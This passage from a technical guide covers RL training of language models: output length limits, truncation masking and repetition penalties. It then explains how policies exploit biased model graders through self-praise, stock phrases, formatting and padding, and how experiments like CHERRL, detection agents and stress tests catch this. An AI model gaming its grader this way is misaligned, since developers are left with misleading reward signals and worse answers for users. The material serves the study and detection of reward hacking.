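Early stopping reduces the number of tokens in a loop, while the change to the loss reduces the influence of any long failure, repetitive or not. MiniMax doesn't give a formula for its combined loss, so it's unclear how much weight long failures kept. The tighter clipping limits the damage a bad batch can do.

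MiniMax doesn't report results with each change removed separately, so we can't tell from its account which changes were necessary. The account is good evidence that the collapse occurs in a large production run, but weaker evidence that any single remedy works.

### Raising the limit in stages

MiniMax raised the limit in steps of 8,000 tokens: 40,000, 48,000, 56,000, 64,000, 72,000 and 80,000. It used several signals to decide when to move on, and names two of them:

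- The perplexity of the generated text had converged.
- The 99th percentile of output lengths was approaching the current limit.

A settled perplexity suggests that the policy is stable enough for longer outputs, and a high 99th percentile of rollout length suggests that some rollouts need more room. But loops can distort the percentile. If more than 1% of rollouts loop until they reach the length limit, the 99th percentile equals the limit even when every other answer is short. Removing these rollouts before calculating the percentile prevents this distortion.

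For the longer stages, MiniMax also dropped problems that the 40,000-token model solved easily and increased the share of hard mathematics and programming problems. The final model scored 86.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), compared with 83.3% for the 40,000-token version. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it scored 56.0%, compared with 55.6%. We can't credit all of these gains to the longer limit, because the final model had also trained for longer and on harder problems.

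Smaller projects often start with much lower limits. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose training began with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Its accuracy fell at first as it learned to compress its reasoning, then recovered after 1,000 to 2,000 steps. When the developers raised the limit to 16,000, the average response grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%.

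*rStar2-Agent* (2025), which trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with code tools, kept the rollout limit at 8,000 tokens even when more than 10% of rollouts exceeded it. It raised the limit to 12,000 after 300 steps because by then that share had settled at around 10% and both the training reward and the test scores had stopped improving.

A low starting limit can also do lasting harm. Li, Huang and colleagues (*Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, 2026) trained small coding models and found that a tight initial limit made outputs shorter and less varied, and that they stayed that way after the limit was raised. The effect was stronger when the limit was tighter or the models trained under it for longer, and beyond a certain point the models barely recovered. The model in *rStar2-Agent* may have avoided this because its answers averaged about 1,000 tokens at the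 start, well below its first limit.

Raising the token limit in stages may mainly save time. In *MiroMind-M1*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a limit of 16,000 tokens for the first 1,200 steps and 32,000 after that. A parallel run that used the 32,000 limit throughout reached competitive accuracy but trained more slowly. This comparison doesn't test whether staging prevents a collapse like M1's, which occurred at much longer lengths and despite staging.

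### DAPO's filter and length penalty

*DAPO* argues that scoring every truncated rollout as a failure adds noise to the reward, because it can penalize sound reasoning just for being too long. The paper tests two alternatives.

*Overlong filtering* masks every rollout that hits the limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes this as a formula:

loss = −Σ(mᵢ × Sᵢ) / Σ(mᵢ × Lᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the sum of the usual token terms for rollout i, and Lᵢ is its length. The mask mᵢ is 1 if the rollout contains an end-of-text token and 0 otherwise, so a truncated rollout adds nothing to the gradient or the token count.

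*Soft overlong punishment* adds a length term to the reward for correctness. With L as the length of the rollout, L_max as the output limit and L_cache as the width of the penalty zone, the term is:

- 0, if L ≤ L_max − L_cache
- (L_max − L_cache − L) / L_cache, if L_max − L_cache < L ≤ L_max
- −1, if L > L_max

DAPO set L_max to 20,480 and L_cache to 4,096, so the penalty begins after 16,384 tokens. At 18,432 tokens, the penalty is (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5. DAPO gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1, so at this length the total is 0.5 for a correct answer and −1.5 for a wrong one. A correct answer of exactly 20,480 tokens gets 0, which is still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

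The team added its techniques one after another and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts. Filtering raised the score from 30 to 36, a higher upper limit for clipping raised it to 38, and the soft penalty raised it to 41. Because each step builds on the previous ones, the results don't show what the soft penalty would do without the filter. The test has only 30 problems, worth 3.3 points each, so filtering gained the equivalent of about two problems and the soft penalty about one.

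### Whether masking encourages longer outputs

Masking every truncated rollout makes it better for a policy that can't solve a problem to run past the limit than to give a wrong answer. In the group of eight, each short wrong answer gets −0.41 when the program leaves out the loop, while the loop gets nothing.

*rStar2-Agent* found that filtering out truncated rollouts brought no benefit and increased the share of overlong rollouts. The paper suggests that many of these rollouts were repetitive and that the policy needed negative feedback to stop producing them. When truncated rollouts were scored as failures instead, a sudden rise in overlong outputs usually corrected itself within a few steps.

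*VL Norm* (2025) tested both DAPO techniques with a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Neither technique helped. Filtering produced the longest responses and the soft penalty the shortest.

Differences in the output limit explain much of the disagreement about filtering out cut-off rollouts. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested filtering at four successive limits. It clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the run without filtering scored between 1.2 and 2.9 points higher on four sets of test results.

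The developers attribute the last result to shorter answers, which were more likely to fit within the test limit of 32,000 tokens. When they raised the limit to 64,000, the gap narrowed on three of the four sets but stayed at about 3 points on the fourth, so shorter answers probably explain only part of the difference.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, found a similar pattern. Filtering out truncated rollouts helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens it helped little and made outputs longer, and more of the truncated rollouts were repetitive or never-ending. A short limit cuts off a lot of ordinary reasoning, so treating every truncated rollout as a failure is often unfair, but more of them are real failures when the limit is long.

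Some rollouts would exceed almost any length limit. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested models based on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that similar shares of answers were truncated at limits of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Most answers that exceeded the lower limit therefore also exceeded the higher one, so masking them would protect very little reasoning that was close to finishing.

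This pattern doesn't always hold. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* cites an earlier project, Skywork-OR1, that saw no clear benefit from filtering even at 8,000 tokens. A developer can check a given run by reading a sample of its truncated rollouts and counting how many were still making progress.

### How length penalties affect correct answers

Scoring truncated rollouts as failures already pushes the policy toward shorter responses. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses exceeded the 3,072-token limit at the start of training, and that share fell as the policy adapted. But shorter responses alone aren't evidence of better reasoning, and *PAEC* acknowledges that a larger limit might help models that need long reasoning.

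A soft penalty can reduce the reward even for an answer that finished and was correct. Suppose that, under DAPO's settings, six of eight rollouts give short correct answers (reward 1), one gives a correct answer after 18,432 tokens (reward 0.5) and one gives a short wrong answer (reward −1). The advantages are +0.47 for each short correct answer, −0.28 for the long correct one and −2.56 for the wrong one. The update therefore discourages every token of the long correct answer, including any useful checks in it.

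On a harder problem, the penalty may have no effect. If the 18,432-token answer is the only success and the other seven rollouts are short failures, its advantage is +2.65 with or without the penalty. The normalisation cancels the difference because the group contains only two reward values. DAPO's penalty is therefore most likely to discourage a long correct answer when the policy has already found shorter correct ones.

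That makes the penalty less harmful than its formula suggests, but it can still reduce accuracy. *VL Norm* attributes the poor result of the soft penalty to shorter responses, which limited exploration. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found that an explicit length penalty shortened outputs but worsened performance.

Later recipes differ on whether to use a length penalty. *MiniMax-M1* adopted DAPO's, and *MindGPT-4ov* (2025), for a model that handles images and text, also penalises outputs just below its length limit. *UloRL* (2025), on training with very long outputs, lists three elements taken from DAPO, which include neither the filter nor the length penalty.

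*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a 12,000-token limit and no filtering in a training stage based on human preferences, to encourage shorter answers. Scores improved on nearly every benchmark, and the developers credit the stage with reducing verbose and repetitive text, but they report no matching run with filtering.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a later recipe that keeps CISPO's per-token normalisation and still raises the maximum context length in stages, now separately for each type of task. The policy earns more for finishing a task quickly compared with a reference time, and the paper mentions no penalty on token count. The speed reward can discourage long outputs, but it also rewards the policy for running tools in parallel. The paper doesn't mention a repetition stop either, though MiniMax may have kept it.

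### MiroMind-M1's repetition penalty

A penalty can target the repeated text instead of the total length. Li, Xiao and colleagues subtract a repetition score f from each rollout's reward before calculating the advantages:

adjusted reward = R − f

f = tokens inside the detected loop / all tokens in the rollout

The score f ranges from 0 to 1. If a rollout starts looping at token 5,000 and continues to token 40,000, f is 35,000 / 40,000 = 0.875. If the loop starts at token 35,000 instead, f is 0.125. The penalty is adaptive in that, at a given total length, it is larger when the loop starts earlier.

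In the group of eight, a score of −0.875 changes the loop's advantage from −0.38 to −1.90, while the advantage of the six short failures moves from −0.38 to −0.03. This discourages looping much more strongly than an ordinary wrong answer. But the loop still supplies 71% of the tokens in a per-token loss, and the negative advantage on each is now five times as large. Without early stopping or a different way of averaging the loss, this could worsen the build-up of negative gradients that MiniMax described.

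Early stopping also makes the penalty smaller. If a detector stops the same rollout at 8,000 tokens, only 3,000 of them are in the loop, so f falls to 0.375. The loop's advantage becomes −1.23, although the policy made the same mistake. A developer who combines the two methods may want a fixed penalty for stopped loops.

The MiroMind team trained its 7-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty, and the accuracy curves on AIME 2024 and 2025 were steadier with it. This is more direct evidence than MiniMax offers for its remedies, but it comes from one model and one type of task. The team also credits the penalty, a more accurate grader and staged limits with helping to shorten the model's answers.

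The recipe is unclear about how to treat rollouts that exceed the limit. In the general description, they receive zero reward, but in the account of the 7-billion-parameter run, the team discarded them. These treatments affect the policy differently, so anyone reproducing the result should check the released training code.

The main risk is penalising useful repetition. *rStar2-Agent* tried a related method that made correct rollouts less likely to enter the update if they contained repeated word sequences, and reasoning scores fell. The detector often flagged rollouts in which the model checked its result by making two similar tool calls with different inputs. A penalty based on long, continuous loops should make this mistake less often than one that counts any repeated phrase.

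### Separating loops from unfinished reasoning

The developer doesn't have to treat every truncated rollout in the same way. Li, Huang and colleagues mask a rollout only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It reached the maximum length.
- Its answer is correct or incomplete, not wrong.
- Its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them.
- The program selects it at random, with a fixed probability.

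Detected loops therefore stay in the update and receive a negative advantage when they score below the group average, while some unfinished reasoning is not penalized. In the team's experiments, masking all truncated rollouts made accuracy rise quickly and then drop. Partial masking was more stable and reached a higher final accuracy, but masking only 30% of truncated rollouts made outputs lengthen about as fast as masking all of them.

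With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a 4,000-token limit, the complete method scored 23.3% on a programming benchmark, compared with 20.4% for a baseline that used DAPO's clipping without the mask. The complete method also chose the sampling temperature differently, so the mask may not account for the whole gain.

The repetition check compares neighbouring blocks of 128 tokens, so it misses loops in which the length of the repeated passage doesn't divide evenly into 128. It can catch a repeated 16-token sentence but not a 20-token one, because the second block starts at a different point in the sentence. The program would treat the missed loop as unfinished reasoning and might mask it.

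A better detector, such as the exact-match or compression tests, could supply the label instead. The program could score a rollout as a failure if the detector stopped it, and mask some of the rollouts that reached the limit without triggering the detector. False alarms are more likely on tasks that involve copying long files, so for those tasks it would be safer to mask the stopped rollouts too until someone has checked a sample by hand.

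## How a policy exploits a model-based grader, and how that shows in a run

A language model used as a grader has biases that nobody wrote down, unlike a repetition penalty, whose formula anyone can inspect. The grader may give higher scores to long answers, bullet points or friendly closing lines. If it does, training will teach the policy to produce them, whether or not they help the user.

### How a grader's bias spreads

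Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score from a model judge as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The judge usually grades against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The bias is whatever raises the score without making the answer better. If a judge favours answers that praise themselves, the bias spreads like this:

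1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt. They vary by chance, and one or two happen to include a line of self-praise.
2. The judge scores those answers higher than their quality deserves.
3. The training program compares scores within the group, so the self-praising answers get a higher advantage.
4. The update makes every token in them more likely, including the self-praise.
5. More answers in the next batch contain self-praise, so the next update has more of it to reinforce.

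Suppose four of eight answers deserve a score of 0.6 and the other four deserve 0.5. If the judge scores them fairly, their advantages are +1 and −1. If one of the weaker answers includes self-praise and the judge adds 0.2 for it, that answer's advantage rises from −1 to +1.89. The advantage of the four better answers falls from +1 to +0.38, so the update reinforces a weaker answer most strongly.

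Even a tiny bias can have this effect. If all eight answers are equally good and the judge adds 0.01 to the only one that contains self-praise, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also tiny. Once seven of the eight answers contain self-praise, the one without it gets −2.65.

How fast a feature spreads depends on how common it already is. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, show that a small, idealised update changes average quality by about β × Cov(quality, reward). Here β is the size of the update, and the covariance is positive when better answers tend to earn more. The same derivation works for any other property of an answer. For a feature found in a share p of the answers, it gives:

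change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (α + d)

α is the bonus the judge gives for the feature, and d is how much better answers with the feature score on everything else. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01 when 1% of answers have the feature and 0.25 when half do, so the feature spreads about 25 times faster at the halfway point. A hack can therefore go unnoticed for hundreds of steps and then take over quickly. If answers with the feature are otherwise worse, d is negative and the spread is slower, but the feature still spreads as long as the bonus outweighs the loss.

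Quality can fall even while the judge still rewards it. If the score contains only quality and the bonus, the formula for quality becomes:

change in quality ≈ β × [variance of quality + α × p(1 − p) × d]

With a variance of 0.01, a bonus of 0.5 and a d of −0.1, the bracket is about 0.0095 when 1% of answers have the feature, so quality rises. When half of them have it, the bracket is −0.0025, so quality falls. These formulas leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so they show the direction of the effect better than its speed.

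A fixed judge can also become less accurate during training because the policy's answers change. For a judge that compares two answers, Motwani and colleagues measure the average gain in quality from keeping the answer it prefers. This gain equals the average difference in quality between the two answers, multiplied by how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%, where pairs with larger differences count for more in the accuracy. If the average difference is 0.2 and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the policy moves towards answers on which the same judge is right only 45% of the time, the gain becomes −0.01, and each small update makes the answers slightly worse.

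The score from a learned reward model can keep rising while true quality declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported this general pattern before rubric judges became common.

### Length bias in MiniMax-M1

*MiniMax-M1* reports that the generative reward model MiniMax used for open-ended tasks and some science questions rated longer outputs above shorter ones that might have been better, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Training against this grader could have taught the policy to pad its answers.

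The company had already taken care over the grader. It built a test set of human judgements, using several blind ratings for open-ended answers. It also selected training data on which the judgement stayed the same when the two answers swapped positions. To reduce the length bias, it tried three changes before training the policy:

- It trained the grader on answers with a wider range of lengths, sources and quality.
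- It added adversarial examples designed to expose the grader's weaknesses.
- It refined the grader's architecture.

MiniMax found that these offline measures often failed to prevent length bias during reinforcement learning, probably because a fixed test set contains answers from existing models, while the policy keeps producing new kinds of answer. A grader can therefore pass the test and still misjudge the padded answers that the policy writes 500 steps later.

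The team therefore watched throughout the run for outputs that grew longer and earned more reward without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning. When it found this pattern, it recalibrated the grader immediately. It also used reward shaping, value clipping and normalisation to make the reward less sensitive to extreme values caused by superficial features such as length.

The paper omits most of what another developer would need to copy this method: the metrics, the thresholds that triggered recalibration, how the team measured depth of reasoning, what recalibration involved, how often it happened, and whether training paused in the meantime. The account is good evidence that offline fixes can fail in production, but because it includes no comparison with an unmonitored run, it is weak evidence that the online method works.

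A developer could measure the correlation between length and reward within each prompt's group of answers, because all the answers in a group face the same difficulty. If longer answers earn more on tasks with a model grader but not on similar tasks with a rule grader, length bias is a likely explanation.

### CHERRL: planting a known bias

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly which biases the judge has or when the policy began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues built CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL, to make both visible. It uses two judges:

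reward = clean score + α × bias bonus

The clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge. A second judge returns 1 if one chosen feature is present and 0 if not. This second score is weighted by α, set to 0.5, so the feature adds half a point to the reward. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO. Both judges were a 27-billion-parameter model. One set of runs used VerInstruct, a dataset for following instructions, and the other used HealthBench, which contains medical conversations. On each dataset, the team planted four biases in separate runs:

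- *Lexical* bias rewards particular words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a "feel free" closing line on HealthBench.
- *Tone* bias rewards polite or reassuring closing phrases.
- *Self-praise* bias rewards claims that the answer is good or meets the user's needs.
- *Format* bias rewards a fixed structure, which in the VerInstruct run was an explicit division into three parts.

The clean score also comes from a model, so it may have biases of its own. Two authors checked it by hand at 24 training steps and found an average error of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it a useful reference.

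### Dating the onset

Wang and colleagues use two signals to determine when hacking starts. The first is the average gap between the total reward and the clean score. The second is the share of answers containing the planted feature among those with a total reward of at least 0.99. They calculate this share only when at least 20 answers reach that reward, and they smooth both signals over five steps.

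The onset is the earliest step at which both signals pass their thresholds. The team tried gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, and feature shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, which gives 12 combinations. They used the most common onset step as the reference date, and the earliest and latest steps as its range. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means the bias judge found the feature in 16% of all answers.

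Five of the authors labelled 120 answers, without knowing which stage of training they came from, to check whether people could see the same change. Pairs of annotators gave identical labels 85% of the time. The team describes the dates as operational references because different thresholds would give different dates.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs:

| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio | Test score after training |
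|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

The test scores come from HealthBench for the medical runs and from IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the others. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3. Every hacked model scored lower than its clean counterpart, and the self-praise models scored well below where they were before training.

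The policy never exploited the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. The researchers suggest that these features were too rare on those tasks for the policy to discover in the time available. This agrees with the formula above, in which a feature with p near zero hardly spreads.

### Which biases the policy exploits most readily

The *odds ratio* in the table measures how strongly each feature was associated with successful answers during the first 60 steps. It is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer (one with a clean score above 0.5) divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both.

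On each dataset, hacking began earlier when the odds ratio was higher. A feature that often accompanies good answers spreads along with them, even before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the clean part of the reward worked against it at first.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive, but it comes from only six runs. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the relationship held, but their figures don't clearly support that. At a bonus of 0.3, the HealthBench lexical bias had a lower odds ratio than the VerInstruct format bias (0.79 compared with 0.88) but a much earlier onset (step 133 compared with step 316). The same reversal occurred at 1.0. The two runs used different datasets, which may explain the result, but the repeats don't provide independent support for the theory.

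A larger bonus made hacking start earlier. The HealthBench lexical bias began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5, and at step 70 with 1.0.

Once hacking had begun, its speed depended mainly on how easily the model could produce the feature. In five of the six runs, all except the one with the format bias, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% in the next 100 steps. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded in every lexical trial, 99% of tone trials and 95% of self-praise trials, but only 66% of format trials.

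The size of the bonus had little effect on this stage. At all three settings, the format bias took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of answers. GRPO's normalisation may partly explain this, since a larger bonus also increases the standard deviation it is divided by.

Small biases towards things the policy already does well therefore deserve the most attention when choosing a judge. A judge's preference for a stock phrase may look harmless in testing, but the policy can produce that phrase in any answer and may already use it in good ones.

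### Finding the onset from training logs

CHERRL has two separate scores only because the researchers planted the bias. To test whether a detector could work without them, they built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model that examines saved training logs. It has access to the step number, prompt, answer, rubric and total reward, but not the clean score or the bias bonus.

The agent compares answers from early and late in the run and looks for a feature that has become more common. It then writes code to count that feature at different steps, narrows down when the increase began, and reads high-scoring answers from around that point. If the checks confirm no suspected feature, it can finish without raising an alarm.

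The team compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on several models, and with two simpler monitors. The simpler monitors read three examples, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and one of them also saw the reward. Each error below is the total over the six hacked runs:

| Detector | Runs missed | Distance from onset date (steps) | Distance outside onset range (steps) |
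|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 120 | 11 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 167 | 20 |
| Claude Code workflow, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 198 | 80 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 0 | 269 | 86 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 0 | 274 | 224 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 0 | 420 | 329 |
| Simple monitor | 3 | 217, detected runs only | 172, detected runs only |
| Simple monitor with reward | 3 | 300, detected runs only | 255, detected runs only |

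The best agent missed the reference date by 20 steps on average. Most of its error came from the format run, where hacking increased gradually, though its answer still fell within the range. The Claude Code workflow had a larger error with the same Qwen model, so the specialised method seems to have helped.

Reading individual answers was much less reliable, because a friendly closing line looks normal in any single answer and only a comparison across steps shows that it has spread. Comparing only the first and last steps isn't enough either. In one development run with a different model, the agent did this and dated the onset at step 631 instead of 116, because it had found the point where the hack was obvious.

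An investigation by the best agent cost about 5 cents, so a team could run one often. But the published test was retrospective, so the agent could see the end of the run, when the hack was most visible. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it.

The agent also sometimes dated a hack correctly but explained it wrongly. The version using Qwen3.5-397B dated the HealthBench self-praise hack to within one step but labelled it a formatting template. A developer who changed the rubric because of that label would fix the wrong problem.

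### When hacking makes text more repetitive

*Rubric Curriculum RL* reports a case in which a model both exploited its judge and produced repetitive text. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, scoring each one against a fixed rubric. The reward rose almost to its maximum. But when GPT-5.2 compared the stories with those of the original model, their win rate fluctuated without consistently improving.

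The trained model repeated itself more, raising its score on a measure of repeated word sequences from 11.51 to 13.58. Some stories also contained stray non-English tokens. In one, a character has covered "small-town oddities for" some length of time, but a meaningless token appears in its place. The researchers treat both faults as reward hacking because the judge overlooked them.

The loop detectors described earlier would miss this kind of repetition. The stories were limited to 1,024 tokens, so a rule that requires 3,000 near-certain tokens could never stop one. The text could also become more repetitive without looping, just by reusing more phrases than before.

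The researchers also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. On average, performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

The Rubric Curriculum RL method starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. A frozen copy of the original model compares the policy's stories in pairs, and each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This makes it harder for rewards to reach a ceiling, because a story has to beat the policy's other stories.

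The repetition score fell to 7.52, below that of the original model. Three professional annotators each made 500 comparisons, and the new stories won 70.5% of the time. Both parts of the method seem to matter, but not equally on every task. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the model trained with pairwise rewards but no curriculum won 69.6% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 73.9% for the full method. The model trained with the curriculum but no pairwise rewards won 55.7%. On HealthBench, the curriculum alone produced a gain of 13.4%, compared with 14.6% for the full method.

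The paper reports a single repetition score for each model, with no measure of uncertainty. The result shows that a modest rise in repetition can accompany hacking, but it doesn't establish how large a rise should trigger an alarm.

### What to plot during a run

The most useful plot shows the reward alongside a held-out measure of success. In the hacked CHERRL runs, the total reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. Most projects have no clean score, but developers can test saved copies of the model on problems with known answers or have people compare a sample of outputs.

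Another model judge is a weaker substitute, because it may share the training judge's biases. After training, the VerInstruct self-praise model's score on IFBench had fallen from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a model judge, had risen from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hacked style may have earned higher scores from the Arena-Hard judge.

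Answer length needs separate curves for each type of task, and for successful and failed answers, because a change in the mixture of tasks can otherwise look like a change in the policy's behaviour. Length alone is a poor detector of reward hacking, since better reasoning can also take longer, but it is easy to record and worth plotting beside the held-out measure.

The repetition rate should cover ordinary phrases as well as long loops. One way to measure it is to calculate the share of word sequences that occur more than once in an answer and compare it with the original model's share on the same prompts. Counting characters from unexpected scripts would also catch many stray tokens. Tables, poems and code repeat text for good reasons, so these tasks need their own baselines.

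Comparing the training judge with a second judge, preferably from a different developer, can reveal a bias that only one of them has, but not one they share. Both can score the same sample of answers at regular intervals. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's stay flat, or if the two begin to rank answers differently, someone should read the answers on which they disagree.

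Judges can also disagree when training has helped. Motwani and colleagues' full method raised the rubric score from 45.4 to 50.1 when GPT-5.2 was the judge and from 51.2 to 58.1 with DeepSeek V3.2, but lowered it from 40.8 to 40.0 with Claude 4.5 Opus. In direct comparisons, all three judges preferred the trained model. Disagreement is therefore a reason to look more closely, but doesn't by itself show hacking.

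*Entropy*, which measures how varied the policy's token choices are, can provide further evidence of exploitation. It fell steadily during training on the fixed story rubric but stayed nearly constant with the curriculum. Entropy can also fall during ordinary learning, so a drop is weak evidence without the other plots.

### The evaluator stress test

Plots show that something has changed, but not which feature the grader is rewarding. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) investigates this by changing an answer and scoring it again.

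The test makes five versions of an answer with a different format, for example by removing headings or turning paragraphs into bullet points. It makes five more by paraphrasing the text or extracting its main points while keeping the format. Automatic checks reject versions that change the meaning too much. The test then calculates:

G = format effect / (format effect + content effect + ε)

Each effect is the original score minus the average score of the five changed versions, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A value of G above a threshold suggests that the format accounts for too much of the score, and the best threshold in the experiments was 0.6.

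In one of the paper's examples, a legitimate answer has a format effect of 0.08 and a content effect of 0.15, so G is about 0.35. In another, a repetitive answer full of headings and bullet points gets 8.2 out of 10 from the judge and 5.1 from people. Its format effect is 0.31 and its content effect is −0.12, so G is about 1.6.

That second value matters to anyone implementing the formula because G lies between 0 and 1 only when neither effect is negative, though the paper states that range without the condition. G is also unreliable for accurate paraphrases. A fair judge should score them about the same as the original, so both effects would be close to zero and G would depend mostly on noise. It would be safer to look at the two effects separately and ignore G when both are small.

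The complete detector combines this test with two others. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and raises an alarm when the correlation drops unusually far. The other looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning.

Akter and colleagues tested the detector on 1,200 cases labelled by people, covering summarisation, instruction following, safety and long answers with citations. The abstract reports a *precision* of 74.2%, the share of alarms that were correct, and a *recall* of 78.6%, the share of gamed cases it caught. These match the figures for summarisation with a GPT-4 judge, the best of eight combinations of task and judge, so they can't be averages. A later comparison on all 1,200 cases gives 71.7% and 75.2%, which seem safer to use.

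The paper puts the overall rate of gaming at 17.1%, or about 205 of the 1,200 cases. At the lower figures, the detector would catch about 154 of them, miss about 51 and raise about 61 false alarms. That is accurate enough to flag answers for a person to review, but not to exclude answers from training automatically.

The detector added 2.1% to training time. It also needed people to label 100 samples at the start, and it had to be recalibrated every 20 checkpoints or after a shift in the data. The real overhead may be higher, because tracking agreement with people requires new human scores as the policy changes.

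In a run with a GPT-4 judge, the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the detector raised an alarm at the fourth. Across all conditions, the detector raised an alarm a median of three checkpoints before people began to prefer the baseline. Half of the conditions used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without reinforcement learning, so this lead time may not apply to a GRPO run.

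The stress test works only for hacks that depend on what it changes. It found 76% of hacks that depended on format, but only 14% of confident false statements, 12% of cases where the model agreed with the user to flatter them, and 18% of invented citations. The judge still accepts a false statement after it is reformatted. Correlation tracking caught between 67% and 71% of these three types, which is a good reason to keep some human scoring in a long run.

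The format changes keep an answer's length within 5% of the original, so they don't test for length bias. Testing for it requires a separate comparison with shorter versions that preserve the content. A developer can use a positive result to decide what to change, such as the judge, the data or a penalty added during training.

### Interpreting a rise in reward and length

The figures below are invented. Suppose a team trains a policy with a model judge and tests it every 100 steps on 400 held-out problems with known answers:

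| Step | Average reward | Average length (tokens) | Held-out success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 600 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 720 | 62% |
| 200 | 0.66 | 910 | 61% |
| 300 | 0.73 | 1,180 | 60% |
| 400 | 0.78 | 1,450 | 61% |

The reward has risen by half and answers are 2.4 times as long, but the policy solves no more held-out problems than before. Length bias would explain this, and the curves justify an investigation. Several other causes could produce the same table:

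- The held-out test may be too small. With 400 problems and a success rate of 61%, each result has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the test could miss a small improvement.
- The test may measure the wrong thing. If training has made explanations clearer, a test that checks only final answers won't show it.
- The policy may have improved only on the training prompts, for example by memorising what earns a high score on each one.
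- The team may have changed the mixture of tasks. MiniMax began with rule-graded reasoning problems and gradually added general tasks, and a change like this can alter both reward and length even if the policy stays the same.
- A higher output limit may have let more training answers finish, while the held-out test kept its old limit.
- Someone may have updated the grader during the run, so that 0.78 at step 400 doesn't mean the same as it would have at step 0.

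The team can separate most of these causes by comparing saved checkpoints. It can have the policies from steps 0 and 400 answer the same new prompts, with the same output limit, and score both sets of answers with the same version of the grader. If the difference in reward disappears, the cause was probably memorisation, a change in the tasks or output limit, or an updated grader.

If the difference remains, the next step is to shorten the answers from step 400 to about 600 tokens without removing anything useful, and score them again. If their average reward falls from 0.78 to, for example, 0.56, and people who compare the two versions find nothing important missing, most of the gain came from length. If the score stays near 0.78, the judge is rewarding something other than length, and the team should ask people whether the answers from step 400 are better than those from step 0.

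## How to check individual rollouts for reward hacking

When reward rises but held-out success doesn't, a developer still has to find out which rollouts earned their reward through an exploit. The easiest checks are to run extra tests or compare files. A *monitor* is a model or rule that reads rollouts and flags suspected hacking, and it can find exploits that no test covers. Other methods measure how much of its written reasoning the policy needed, or examine a model's activations.

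It makes sense to start with rollouts that passed the grader and have a large positive advantage, especially any that were the only success in their group, because the update reinforces them most.

### Held-out tests and file checks

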